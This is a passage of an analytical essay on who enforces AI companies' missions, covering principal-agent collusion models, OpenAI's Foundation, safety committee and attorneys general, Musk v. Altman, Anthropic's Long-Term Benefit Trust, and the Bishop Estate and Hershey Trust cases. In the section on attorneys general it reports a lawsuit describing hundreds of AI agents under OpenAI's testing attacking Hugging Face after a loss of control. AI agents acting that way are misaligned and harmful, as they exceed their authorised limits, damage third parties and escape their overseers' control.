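In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with three levels. The principal, at the top, wants work done but can't see how hard anyone is trying. The agent, at the bottom, does the work and would rather make less effort. The supervisor, between them, learns something about the agent's effort and reports it to the principal. The supervisor cares only about his own income.

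In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, and some are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, but an engineer checks a sample and reports how many are bad. If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the owner can get the truth cheaply by paying the engineer a flat wage, since the engineer then gains nothing by lying. The owner can cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports a lot of faults, so the worker takes more care.

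Now suppose the worker and the engineer can make a deal that the owner can't see. A low fault count raises the worker's pay, and he can share the gain with the engineer. Together they do best by reporting whatever number earns the most, whether or not it is true. In this example, the owner gains nothing by employing the engineer.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cited a sociologist's studies of French public bodies, in which foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. He also argued that long relationships make such deals easier to keep, which is a reason against giving enforcers very long terms. For an AI company's enforcer, the hidden reward might be a future job or simply a pleasant working life.

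### Dividing the information

In Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, the government splits the supervisor's job between regulators. In words, the model's main assumptions are:

- Regulators look after themselves and will collude with the company if it pays.
- The company has private information that is worth money to it, and each regulator can learn only part of it.
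- The regulators don't collude with each other.
- The government takes advantage of the split when it sets their rewards.

A regulator who knows only part of a secret can't tell how much the company would pay to keep it. To be sure of a deal, he has to ask for an amount the company would accept whatever the rest of the secret is. This limits what he can get from colluding, so the government can keep him honest with a smaller reward.

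As a cruder example of the argument, suppose a company would gain $100 million by hiding a fault that either of two inspectors could expose alone. It must pay both to stay silent and won't spend more than $100 million in total, so at least one of them gets $50 million or less. A reward of slightly more than $50 million would persuade that inspector to expose the fault. If there were only one inspector, the company could offer them nearly the whole $100 million, so the reward would have to be about twice as large.

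The weakest assumption is that regulators don't collude with each other. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, called it a major weakness of this kind of theory and accepted that perfect collusion would have the same result as having one regulator. He thought giving regulators different information could make collusion harder. He also warned against having two bodies supervise each other, because they can easily agree to be lenient. Anthropic has a mild version of this problem, since its trustees elect most of the directors but have to consult the directors about new trustees.

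The theory implies that AI companies should give enforcers different sources of information. If three enforcers rely only on the same company briefing, that briefing can mislead all of them.

### Three enforcers, with and without a common cause

Suppose three enforcers oversee a company. The company has a 30% chance of capturing each one, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a sound decision. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that one enforcer's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

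Suppose each of three enforcers independently has a 0.3 chance of being captured by the company and a 0.1 chance of wrongly blocking a sound decision. If any one of them may act alone, enforcement fails only when the company has captured all three, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. But the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks a sound decision is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If two have to agree, enforcement fails when the company has captured at least two, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 0.216. The chance of a wrongful block falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028.

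Now suppose their failures are not independent. A common cause, such as a shared appointer or a shared briefing, captures all three enforcers with probability 0.2. When it doesn't, the company captures each one independently with probability 0.125. Each enforcer still fails 30% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all three now fail together about 20% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³) instead of under 3%.

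| Rule | Enforcement fails, separate causes | Enforcement fails, common cause | A sound decision is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Two enforcers, either may act | 9% | 21.3% | 19% |
| Three enforcers, any one may act | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Three enforcers, two must agree | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |

With the common cause of failure, adding enforcers cannot bring the failure rate below 20%. Two enforcers who fail for separate reasons protect the mission better than a hundred who share an appointer, and block far fewer sound decisions. Giving enforcers different appointers, funders and sources of information therefore matters more than increasing their number.

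Whether any one enforcer should be able to act, or two should have to agree, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 5 of every 100 model releases are dangerous. If the enforcers' failures have separate causes, letting any one act stops about one more dangerous release per hundred than requiring two, but wrongly blocks about 23 more sound ones. Before rounding, the two rules break even when a dangerous release does about 24 times as much harm as a wrongful block. With the common cause, letting any one act stops only 0.16 more dangerous releases, and the break-even ratio is about 140. Laffont, using a similar model with two decision-makers, concluded that everyone's approval should be necessary where bad projects are common and mistakes are very harmful, as in public health or security.

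A wrongful block can also be lifted later. If a committee delays a safe model by three weeks to ask for another test, the company loses three weeks of sales, but the release of a dangerous model may be irreversible. This is a reason to let one enforcer order a short delay but require two to agree on a long one.

### When each enforcer waits for the others

An enforcer may stay idle because it expects another to act. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2013) discusses this problem in American financial regulation, where the law lets the securities commission and the commodity futures commission each enforce certain rules that the other has made. Each commission may want a case brought but prefer that the other spend the money and staff time on it. A second enforcer can therefore make enforcement less likely, since a commission with sole responsibility would have brought the case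 itself.

Game theorists call a simple version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the burden of bringing a case is half the benefit an enforcer gets from seeing the rule enforced. One enforcer alone always acts. If two use the same strategy and decide without talking to each other, there is a 25% chance that neither acts. With three, the chance that nobody acts is about 35%.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give the same task. Extra agencies can help when none of them shares the leader's aims. They help less when even one agency's aims are fairly close to the leader's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one. If an AI company already has a conscientious safety committee, adding weaker enforcers could therefore do harm, because the committee might wait for them to act. Ting also found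 that a leader may not need spare agencies if he can take the job away from one that fails. The public usually can't do this to an AI company's enforcer, which strengthens the case for having more than one.

Gersen raised a related objection, that shared authority makes it unclear who is to blame for a failure. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He thereby moved responsibility away from the Foundation, even though its committee has the power to halt a release.

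Designers have several ways to reduce waiting and confusion:

- **A lead enforcer.** One body has to investigate each kind of problem first, and the others can step in after a fixed time.
- **A power to order action.** Gersen described a provision that lets a council of American financial regulators require one of its members' agencies to act against certain firms.
- **Different jobs.** Enforcers who can't do each other's work have less reason to wait. An attorney general can't test a model, and a committee member can't issue a subpoena.
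- **Credit for acting.** An elected official who wins a prominent case may gain more from it than it costs, so he has little reason to leave it to somebody else.

It also helps if enforcers talk to each other, because one who knows that nobody else is acting can stop waiting. But too much coordination can again give their failures a common cause. If one attorney general's office relies on the other's reading of the evidence and that reading is wrong, both will make the same mistake.

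### How far OpenAI's enforcers overlap

OpenAI has more potential enforcers than any other leading AI company, but some of them depend on the same sources.

| Enforcer | Who chooses it | Where its money comes from | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its own directors | Mostly shares in OpenAI | The company, whose board most of the directors also sit on |
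| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation and the company | Mainly the company |
| California's attorney general | California's voters | The state | Meetings and notices, and documents he can demand |
| Delaware's attorney general | Delaware's voters | The state | Notices and her own inquiries |
| Private litigants | Themselves | Their own | Documents and testimony that a court orders |

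The Foundation's board and its committee could easily fail together, because the board chooses the committee and both get most of their information from the company. The two attorneys general don't depend on the company for their jobs or budgets, and they can demand evidence it would rather withhold. They therefore add more protection than two more Foundation committees would.

The overlap depends on the decision. If the company wants to change its mission, it needs the Foundation's written approval, and California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice, so two bodies with different loyalties get a chance to object. But if the company wants to release a dangerous model, only the committee has a clear power to stop it in time. An attorney general could ask a court for an emergency order but would first have to learn of the danger, and the memorandum doesn't require notice of a release.

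Some of these protections also depend on one another. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), the Foundation keeps its control over the company and its right to approve major changes only while it holds its special Class N stock. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. A captured board could therefore remove more than one safeguard with a single vote, and the attorneys general would have to stop it in court or by persuasion.

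The memorandum also doesn't provide for meetings between the Safety and Security Committee, which knows most about safety, and the attorney general's staff, the most independent enforcers. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the staff twice a year, and senior company officials must be available four times a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, can presumably telephone the attorney general's office, but a committee in dispute with management would benefit from a regular private meeting that nobody could treat as a betrayal.

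### Attorneys general as enforcers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI since the restructuring. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and on 29 September he served the company with a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In mid-November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, he sued.

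Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. He describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI can contest all of this in court. Bonta also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. That account conflicts with the company's July announcement. Lawyers who can question employees under oath are more likely to resolve the discrepancy than outsiders comparing public statements.

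The attorney general is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, so one enforcer of the mission is suing another. This is good evidence that he is independent of the Foundation. But his request for civil penalties creates a conflict, because any penalty the Foundation paid would come from the charitable assets he has a duty to protect. He would do better to seek the money from the company.

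Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses, so he did not need his special authority over charities. The memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. Anthropic has no charitable parent, but an attorney general could use the same laws against it if it misled or endangered the public. Such a case would enforce the law rather than the company's mission, though the two overlap when a company makes false statements about safety.

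Elections give attorneys general a reason to act on problems that voters have heard of. The Hugging Face attack was international news. A slow decline in the quality of the Safety and Security Committee's work might matter more, but it would be hard to explain to voters. Attorneys general could also be captured through campaign spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A fund like that could spend against an attorney general who sued an AI company, or the prospect of that spending could deter the lawsuit.

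Technical knowledge is a more immediate weakness. A 2016 survey of state charity regulators by Cindy Lott and colleagues found only about 350 full-time staff across all the states, and lawyers and accountants do most of this work. The offices can hire outsiders for large cases, as the Delaware Department of Justice did when it retained independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help review the restructuring. But these advisers were hired to examine a transaction, and judging whether a model is safe takes other skills.

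The memorandum doesn't fill this gap. Its clause on paying for outside experts covers only the major changes that require advance notice, and no other clause provides money for an expert to examine a model or check the committee's judgment about one. Extending the clause to serious safety incidents would be a small change and would cost OpenAI little compared with a lawsuit.

For those major changes, California's position is stronger. A notice must include all the facts the attorney general needs, and the 21 days don't begin until it does, so OpenAI can't use up the time by sending a vague letter. The attorney general also agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts. If it hadn't, he could argue that his promise no longer binds him. But the notice gives him only time to object. He has no veto, so to stop a change he would still have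 to find a legal ground and persuade a judge.

### Threats to leave, and federal override

A large company can put pressure on a state by threatening to leave. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if opposition blocked the restructuring. The company said it had no plans to leave. When the deal closed, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) listed OpenAI's commitment to stay among the concessions Bonta had won, along with the protection of charitable assets and safety.

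An official who presents a company's presence as a victory has shown the company that he would not like to lose it. The commitment is also weaker than it sounds, because the memorandum makes it subject to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' legal duties. If the directors decided that the mission or those duties required a move, they would only have to notify the attorney general.

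Moving its headquarters would not by itself free OpenAI from California's charity law, as long as its nonprofit still did business or held assets in the state. A threat to move would work mainly through politics, since no attorney general wants the blame for lost jobs. Delaware has few OpenAI jobs to lose, but its government depends heavily on the fees that companies pay to incorporate there, and some well-known companies have moved their incorporation to Texas. A threat to leave both states at once could therefore make both enforcers fail together.

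The federal government could also weaken both offices at once. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, which the president cannot do by executive order.

The attorneys general's authority over charities would probably survive most such acts because it is much older than AI and also applies to hospitals and museums. Bonta's November lawsuit is more vulnerable to preemption. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop AI, OpenAI could argue that a nuisance case about its testing amounts to such regulation.

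### Private litigants and Musk v. Altman

American courts generally let only the attorney general sue to enforce a charity's purpose, though some states make exceptions for people such as a charity's own directors or those with a special interest in it. The rule protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions, but if the attorney general does nothing, there may be no one else who can sue.

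Elon Musk tested this rule when he sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by turning the organization into a moneymaking business and had unjustly enriched themselves. He had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject both claims because he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

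The case therefore decided very little about who may enforce OpenAI's mission. The jury did not say whether OpenAI had abandoned that mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct barred him from suing. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* noted that the verdict left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI lab have standing (the legal right to sue) when the lab turns toward profit. The judge had let Musk's claims go to trial, so she had not ruled donors out, but one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

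The verdict does show how time limits make it hard to enforce a mission. A company usually drifts from its purpose in small steps. If a donor sues after an early step, the company can reply that nothing serious has happened, but if the donor waits until the change is obvious, the three-year limit may have passed. An enforcer with regular access to the company has less need to guess what is happening there and less excuse for acting late.

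Musk's case also illustrates the main arguments for and against private litigants. OpenAI couldn't dismiss him, cut his budget or control what he asked, and the trial produced sworn testimony about the Safety and Security Committee that nobody had been able to get before. But he owned a competing AI business, which would have gained if a court had undone the restructuring. A litigant can be independent of the company without caring about its mission, and in the earlier example such a litigant would raise the rate of wrongful blocks.

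California compromises between letting everyone sue and leaving enforcement to one official. Its attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue over a charity on the public's behalf, under the attorney general's supervision. The relator pays for the suit and does the work, and the attorney general can refuse permission to a competitor with a weak case. But a relator can't proceed if the attorney general has decided to protect the company.

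### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its founders and its employees all have some power over the company. Whether they are overlapping enforcers depends on who threatens the mission.

Investors who wanted faster releases would have to win over or get past the trust to control the board, and they would need the founders' help to win a general vote of stockholders. The trustees have no shares, and the founders have their own reasons for wanting to keep control. A designer should want barriers like these, which could fail for different reasons.

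The arrangement is much weaker if the threat comes from the founders, who run the company. They can't be counted on to enforce the mission against themselves, so the trust is the only enforcer left. If Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement is right, the founders and employees can together overrule it.

Requiring the employees' agreement gives some protection. Employees know more about the company's conduct than any trustee, and many joined because of its mission. But they work for the founders, and many own shares whose value depends on the same decisions. With the numbers from the earlier example, if founders and employees each had a 30% chance of supporting a harmful change, both would support it 9% of the time if they judged independently, but about 21% of the time if the common cause influenced both. The employees' vote is therefore a weaker check than it would be if they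 had no financial stake. They may do more for the mission by telling the trustees what they see than by voting.

The founders could use their power to correct a trust that had gone wrong on its own or to overrule one that was right to oppose them. This makes them a rival centre of control, which is sometimes useful but does not substitute for another enforcer.

Anthropic's stock market listing has given another group the power to sue. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over its directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's size the $2 million threshold applies, and thousands of investors could meet it. Winning would be hard, because courts defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice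 a reasonable person could defend. Investors could also sue for opposite reasons, either because Anthropic released a model too soon or because it waited too long.

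## The risk of an unaccountable guardian

Most of the safeguards described so far take away somebody's power over an enforcer. If they all work, the company can't dismiss the enforcer, cut its budget or control what it knows, and perhaps nobody else can either. The argument for accepting that risk has four premises:

1. The company will come under pressure to abandon its mission.
2. An enforcer who depends on the company will give way to that pressure.
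3. Insulation makes an enforcer less dependent.
4. An insulated enforcer's mistakes will cost less than capture would.

### Testing the argument for insulation

Anthropic is under financial pressure, whoever owns its shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic needs revenue from new models to meet those commitments. Competition adds to the pressure. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wondered in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether less cautious Chinese models would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

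An enforcer is useful even if the mission and the business conflict only occasionally, and OpenAI's original restructuring plan is evidence that they can. Safety can also be good for business, since few customers want a model that attacks other companies. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to refuse investors' demands, but the company still needs money for computers.

Some dependent enforcers don't give way. OpenAI's old board dismissed Sam Altman although it relied on the company's staff for everything, and the Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for two delays. People like that would need little protection, but a designer can't be sure of choosing them, and can't judge the character of those who will hold the seats in twenty years. The argument for protecting enforcers works just as well if dependent ones only give way more often than independent ones. An enforcer who decides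 every close case in the company's favour can do a lot of harm without ever feeling bullied.

Insulating enforcers may not make them less dependent because, as Barkow argued about government agencies, insulation often protects against the wrong people. A trustee with a secure seat and salary may still rely on the company for every important fact. According to a remark in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the real distribution of power in an AI company may not even match its documents. The remedy is to close several routes to capture at once, but closing each route may also leave fewer people able to influence an enforcer who has gone wrong.

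The argument over insulating an enforcer depends on how its mistakes compare with the harm of capture. A captured enforcer approves whatever the company wants, so the public gets roughly the company it would have had without an enforcer, plus some false reassurance. An insulated enforcer could be more harmful at its worst, because it could do things no ordinary company would do, such as driving out competent executives or using the business to promote a private cause.

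How much damage an unaccountable guardian can do depends on its powers. A committee that can only halt releases will mostly cause delays, which need not be permanent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could be more dangerous because it chooses most of the directors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Trustees with a harmful plan would have to find directors willing to carry it out, and those directors would owe legal duties to the company.

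The cost of mistakes also depends on how long they last. Suppose insulation lowers the chance of capture by *d*. Suppose there is also a chance *r* that the enforcer turns out to be bad for some other reason, such as laziness or poor judgment, and that insulation keeps a bad enforcer in office for *L* extra years. Insulation is then worth having if

*d* × (total cost of capture) > *r* × *L* × (yearly cost of a bad enforcer).

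With invented values of 25% for *d*, 10% for *r* and three years for *L*, capture has to do more than 1.2 times as much harm as one year of a bad enforcer (0.1 × 3 ÷ 0.25). If nobody can remove the enforcer for twenty years, capture has to do more than eight times as much harm. A designer can do little about the harm from capture but a great deal about *L*.

Even if all four premises are true, they justify protecting an enforcer only from the company and its allies, not from a court, a regulator or anyone else who has nothing to gain from a compliant enforcer.

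### A mission too vague to judge by

Anyone who wants to correct a guardian needs a way to show that it has failed. A purpose as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity" makes this difficult. Suppose Anthropic's trustees choose directors who hold back a powerful medical model for a year. The trustees can say they may have prevented a disaster. If they choose directors who release it at once, they can point to the patients it has helped. Both choices fit the purpose, so a critic can't use it to prove that either was a failure.

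Experts cited by ABC News said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Kreps worried that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Trustees drawn from the same circles could share that belief.

English judges dealt with a similar problem in *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), where a woman had left money for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved. Sir William Grant held that this was not a valid trust because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". On appeal a year later, Lord Eldon added that a court must be able to tell when a trustee is administering a trust badly. The law makes an exception for charities, partly because a public official can enforce their purposes. Delaware law allows some purpose trusts that are not charities, which lets Anthropic's trust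 exist but doesn't make its purpose any easier for a judge to apply.

A precise mission would have its own problems. A rule written in 2021 about the dangerous abilities of that year's models would be useless or misleading by now, and a company could follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Trustees need a broad mission so they can respond to things nobody foresaw.

The better solution is to keep the purpose broad and give the trustees narrower duties. These could include attending most meetings, declaring their outside interests, reading the company's main risk reports before electing directors, and filling an empty board seat within 90 days. A judge could enforce all of these without deciding what benefits humanity. The trust would have broken the 90-day rule in 2026, when it left a seat on Anthropic's board empty for months.

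Such duties would cover neglect and dishonesty but not bad judgment. Trustees could do all their reading and still choose the wrong directors. Deciding whether to keep those trustees is more like an election than a trial, so someone other than a judge has to do it.

### Beneficiaries who can't vote or sue

Stockholders can vote against directors or sell their shares, customers can switch to a competitor, and the beneficiaries of a family trust can sue. Humanity as a whole can't do any of these things. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm have never bought anything from the company that made it, and many haven't been born yet.

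For charities, the state's attorney general fills most of this gap, and the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) noted that a probate court can also act on its own initiative. Nobody has an equally clear duty to supervise Anthropic's trust, and the stockholders who can enforce the trust's agreement are among the people whose financial interests the trust is supposed to resist.

Letting everyone sue on humanity's behalf would invite lawsuits from competitors, cranks and people who disagree with the trustees. It would be more practical for the trust agreement to name one organisation as the public's representative. Neither the company nor the trustees would choose its head. The organisation could inspect the trust's records and ask a court to enforce the trustees' duties, and a fixed fund would pay its costs.

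No representative could know what eight billion people want, let alone future generations. But most people would object to trustees who enrich themselves or stop turning up, and a representative could act on those objections without claiming special insight into the good of humanity.

### Guardians who choose their own successors

Anthropic's trust is self-perpetuating, meaning its members choose their successors. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reported that the trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of the company's board. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. Three trustees who agree can therefore stay in office indefinitely and fill the other two seats with like-minded people.

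The main advantage of letting trustees choose their successors is that no outsider can take over the trust by gaining the right to appoint its members. If the first trustees understand the mission, they can look for others who do. But they can pass on their blind spots just as easily. Mowshowitz complained that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, its members have no obvious reason to see this as a problem, and nobody outside can make them appoint more AI safety specialists.

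Trustees can also escape accountability when outsiders choose them. Outsiders chose the trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate, while the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania chose its own, and both trusts went wrong.

### The Bishop Estate

In 1884, Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop left her estate, about a tenth of the Hawaiian kingdom's land, to found schools for Hawaiian children. The land made her trust the wealthiest charity in Hawaii. Her will directed the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court, acting as private individuals, to choose its five trustees.

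Governors appointed the justices who chose the trustees, and trusteeships became political prizes, even though senior judges are respected, familiar with the duties of trustees and independent of the estate. The trustees of the 1990s included a former president of the state senate, a former speaker of the house and a close friend of the governor who had appointed the justices, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees of Hawaii's Wealthiest Charity Make Changes to Quell Criticism*.

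The pay made the seats very attractive. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* reported that a trustee's annual pay had risen more than tenfold from $50,000 within a couple of decades. *New trustees won't be permanent* (Smyser, 1999) put it at over $800,000 by 1999 and described how each trustee acted as chief executive of one part of the estate. The trustees were therefore doing the work of the managers they should have been overseeing. Critics in the Los Angeles Times' *Trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate Come Under Increasing Fire* accused them of interfering even in the schools' yearbooks and T-shirt designs.

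It took more than two years of public conflict to remove them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, begins an audit. |
| August 1997 | A group of prominent citizens publishes "Broken Trust", a newspaper article calling for the removal of all but one trustee. The governor orders an investigation. |
| December 1997 | Four of the five justices give up their role in choosing trustees. |
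| 1998 | Attorney General Margery Bronster asks the probate court, which supervises trusts, to remove all five trustees. |
| April 1999 | The state senate refuses to confirm Bronster for another term. |
| 6 May 1999 | A judge permanently removes one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, after two of her colleagues sue. |
| 7 May 1999 | Another judge, Kevin Chang, temporarily removes four trustees, including Lindsey, and accepts the fifth's resignation. |
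| December 1999 | The last of the five leaves for good. |

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate* (1998) reported Bronster's complaint that the trustees mixed their own interests with the schools', drained the trust's assets and obstructed her investigation. The decisive threat came from the IRS, which was prepared to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. Losing the exemption could have cost the estate tens of millions of dollars a year, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) estimated. Chang ruled that the trustees had committed a breach of trust by refusing to step down in the face of that threat.

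Outside appointment failed as a safeguard. The justices came from outside the estate but were involved in the politics around it. They had also insisted for years that they could choose trustees as private citizens and then decide those trustees' cases as judges, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006). So the people best placed to correct the trustees were the ones who had picked them. The trustees were finally forced out by a federal agency and a lower court, neither of which had helped choose them.

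In some respects, the people who corrected the trustees suffered more for it than the trustees did. A columnist wrote in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Bishop trustees are masters of delay* (1999) that Bronster had lost her job because of the struggle. In a later insurer-funded settlement, the former trustees admitted no misconduct and paid nothing themselves, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insurer to Pay $25 Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii*. Removing the trustees protected the estate but may not have done much to deter others.

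### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphans in 1909, and he later gave its trust most of his shares in his chocolate company. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes at Hershey Foods, and more than half its money was in Hershey stock. The trust's board members chose their own successors.

That July, the public learned that the board was seeking a buyer for the company. The trustees had a respectable reason to sell. A bad decade for chocolate could have hurt the school, and prudent trustees usually spread their investments. Officials in the state attorney general's office had encouraged the trust to diversify. But residents of Hershey, the town that had grown up around the factory, feared losing their jobs and protested.

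The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. In early September a judge temporarily barred the trust from making a deal. The board considered a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, then voted 10 to 7 on 17 September to abandon the sale. State legislators soon passed a law requiring such trusts to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company.

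The trustees may not have been the ones who needed correcting. In a 2008 study of Hershey's share price during the dispute, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's own. That $850 million would have belonged to a school for poor children. But share prices don't measure what the company meant to the town, and Milton Hershey had cared about the town as well as the school.

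In 2002 the trust lacked an important safeguard, an agreed procedure for decisions that would change it permanently. If the trustees had been required to give notice and explain their plan, they might have settled earlier whether they served only the school or also the town. Instead, the attorney general settled it for them while he was running for governor. An attorney general can correct a guardian for reasons that have little to do with the guardian's purpose.

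In 2006 the trust paid about $12 million for a struggling golf course, far more than some appraisals suggested it was worth. The board included a prominent outsider, a former state attorney general, but this did not prevent the purchase. After an investigation, the trust agreed with the attorney general's office in 2013 to new rules on pay, conflicts of interest and buying property. The office later accused the board of breaking that agreement. A second settlement in July 2016 required several long-serving members to leave, limited members to ten years in office and restricted their pay.

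The board's power to choose its own members failed as a safeguard here because colleagues who had served together for years were slow to remove each other. Written rules without a strong penalty also failed. The attorney general corrected both problems, but only a decade after the golf course purchase, a delay that would be far too long for an AI company.

### Four ways to correct a guardian

A company has a reason to remove a troublesome guardian, so someone else should decide whether the guardian has failed. Courts, new constituencies, delayed amendments and outside nominators can all help.

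Removal by a court worked in Hawaii, although slowly. A judge needs evidence and has no stake in the company's next product. But judges are reluctant to second-guess honest decisions, so court removal works better against self-dealing and neglect than against poor judgment. The trust agreement should specify who can bring a case and on what grounds.

An AI company's agreement should also settle whether a trustee stays in office during a lawsuit over their removal. In Hawaii, Chang suspended the trustees before a full trial because leaving them in charge was dangerous. Lisa Cook needed an order keeping her in office to protect her from a president who wanted to fill her seat. The agreement could make the rule depend on who brings the case. If the company does, the trustee would stay until judgment. If an attorney general or an independent representative does, the court could suspend the trustee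 and appoint a temporary replacement whom the company doesn't choose.

A guardian's authority could expire after, say, ten years unless a different group votes to renew it. The guardian would then have to satisfy somebody besides itself, and the voters could consider bad judgment that no court would punish.

If an AI company's trust expired unless it was renewed, the company could get rid of it by causing a deadlock. America's early central banks ended because their charters were not renewed. Congress gave the first bank a twenty-year charter in 1791 and let it expire in 1811 after votes to renew it narrowly failed. It chartered another in 1816, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal in 1832 and the charter expired in 1836. Opponents of both banks only had to prevent a renewal, which is easier than passing a law to abolish a bank. A safer rule is that the trustees lose their seats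 when a renewal fails, and the trust's powers pass to new trustees.

Choosing the voters is difficult. Employees know the company best but depend on it. The company could easily influence a vote of users, since it controls the product they use. A panel of retired judges, scientists and public officials would be more independent, but somebody would have to choose the panel. No group is ideal, but the one chosen only has to be less dependent on the company than the trustees' critics inside the company are.

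A supermajority could be allowed to change the guardian's rules, but only by voting for the change twice, a year apart. Sweden's parliament similarly can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with an election in between. The delay helps distinguish lasting objections to the institution's design from anger about one decision. If Anthropic's trust elected directors who held back a model, a vote to weaken the trust would take effect too late to save that launch.

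After the founders' control ends, ordinary stockholders could abolish Anthropic's trust with an 85% vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The high threshold protects the trust from a temporary shift in investor opinion, but it also means that holders of just over 15% of the vote could keep in place a trust that everyone else considers hopeless.

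Other institutions could nominate some of the members. After giving up their own role, the four Hawaiian justices suggested that respected Hawaiian organisations establish a selection process, subject to the probate court's approval. *Masters Report on the Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure* (Matsubara, 1999) records that the interim trustees who took over in 1999 asked the court to create a procedure. A screening committee now proposes candidates and the court chooses among them, so neither can put a politician's friend in office on its own.

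At Harvard University, members of the main governing board choose their own successors, but a second board, elected by graduates, must consent. A similar check might suit Anthropic's trust, because trustees could still look for people who understand the mission, while an outside body could reject unsuitable candidates.

If outsiders filled two of the trust's five seats, the other three trustees would keep their majority. But the outsiders could see the trust's records, publish a dissent or go to court, much as two Bishop trustees did when they sued Lindsey. The institutions that nominate them could have no financial ties to the company, which rules out the many universities that receive its grants or buy its products in bulk.

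### Anthropic's employee vote

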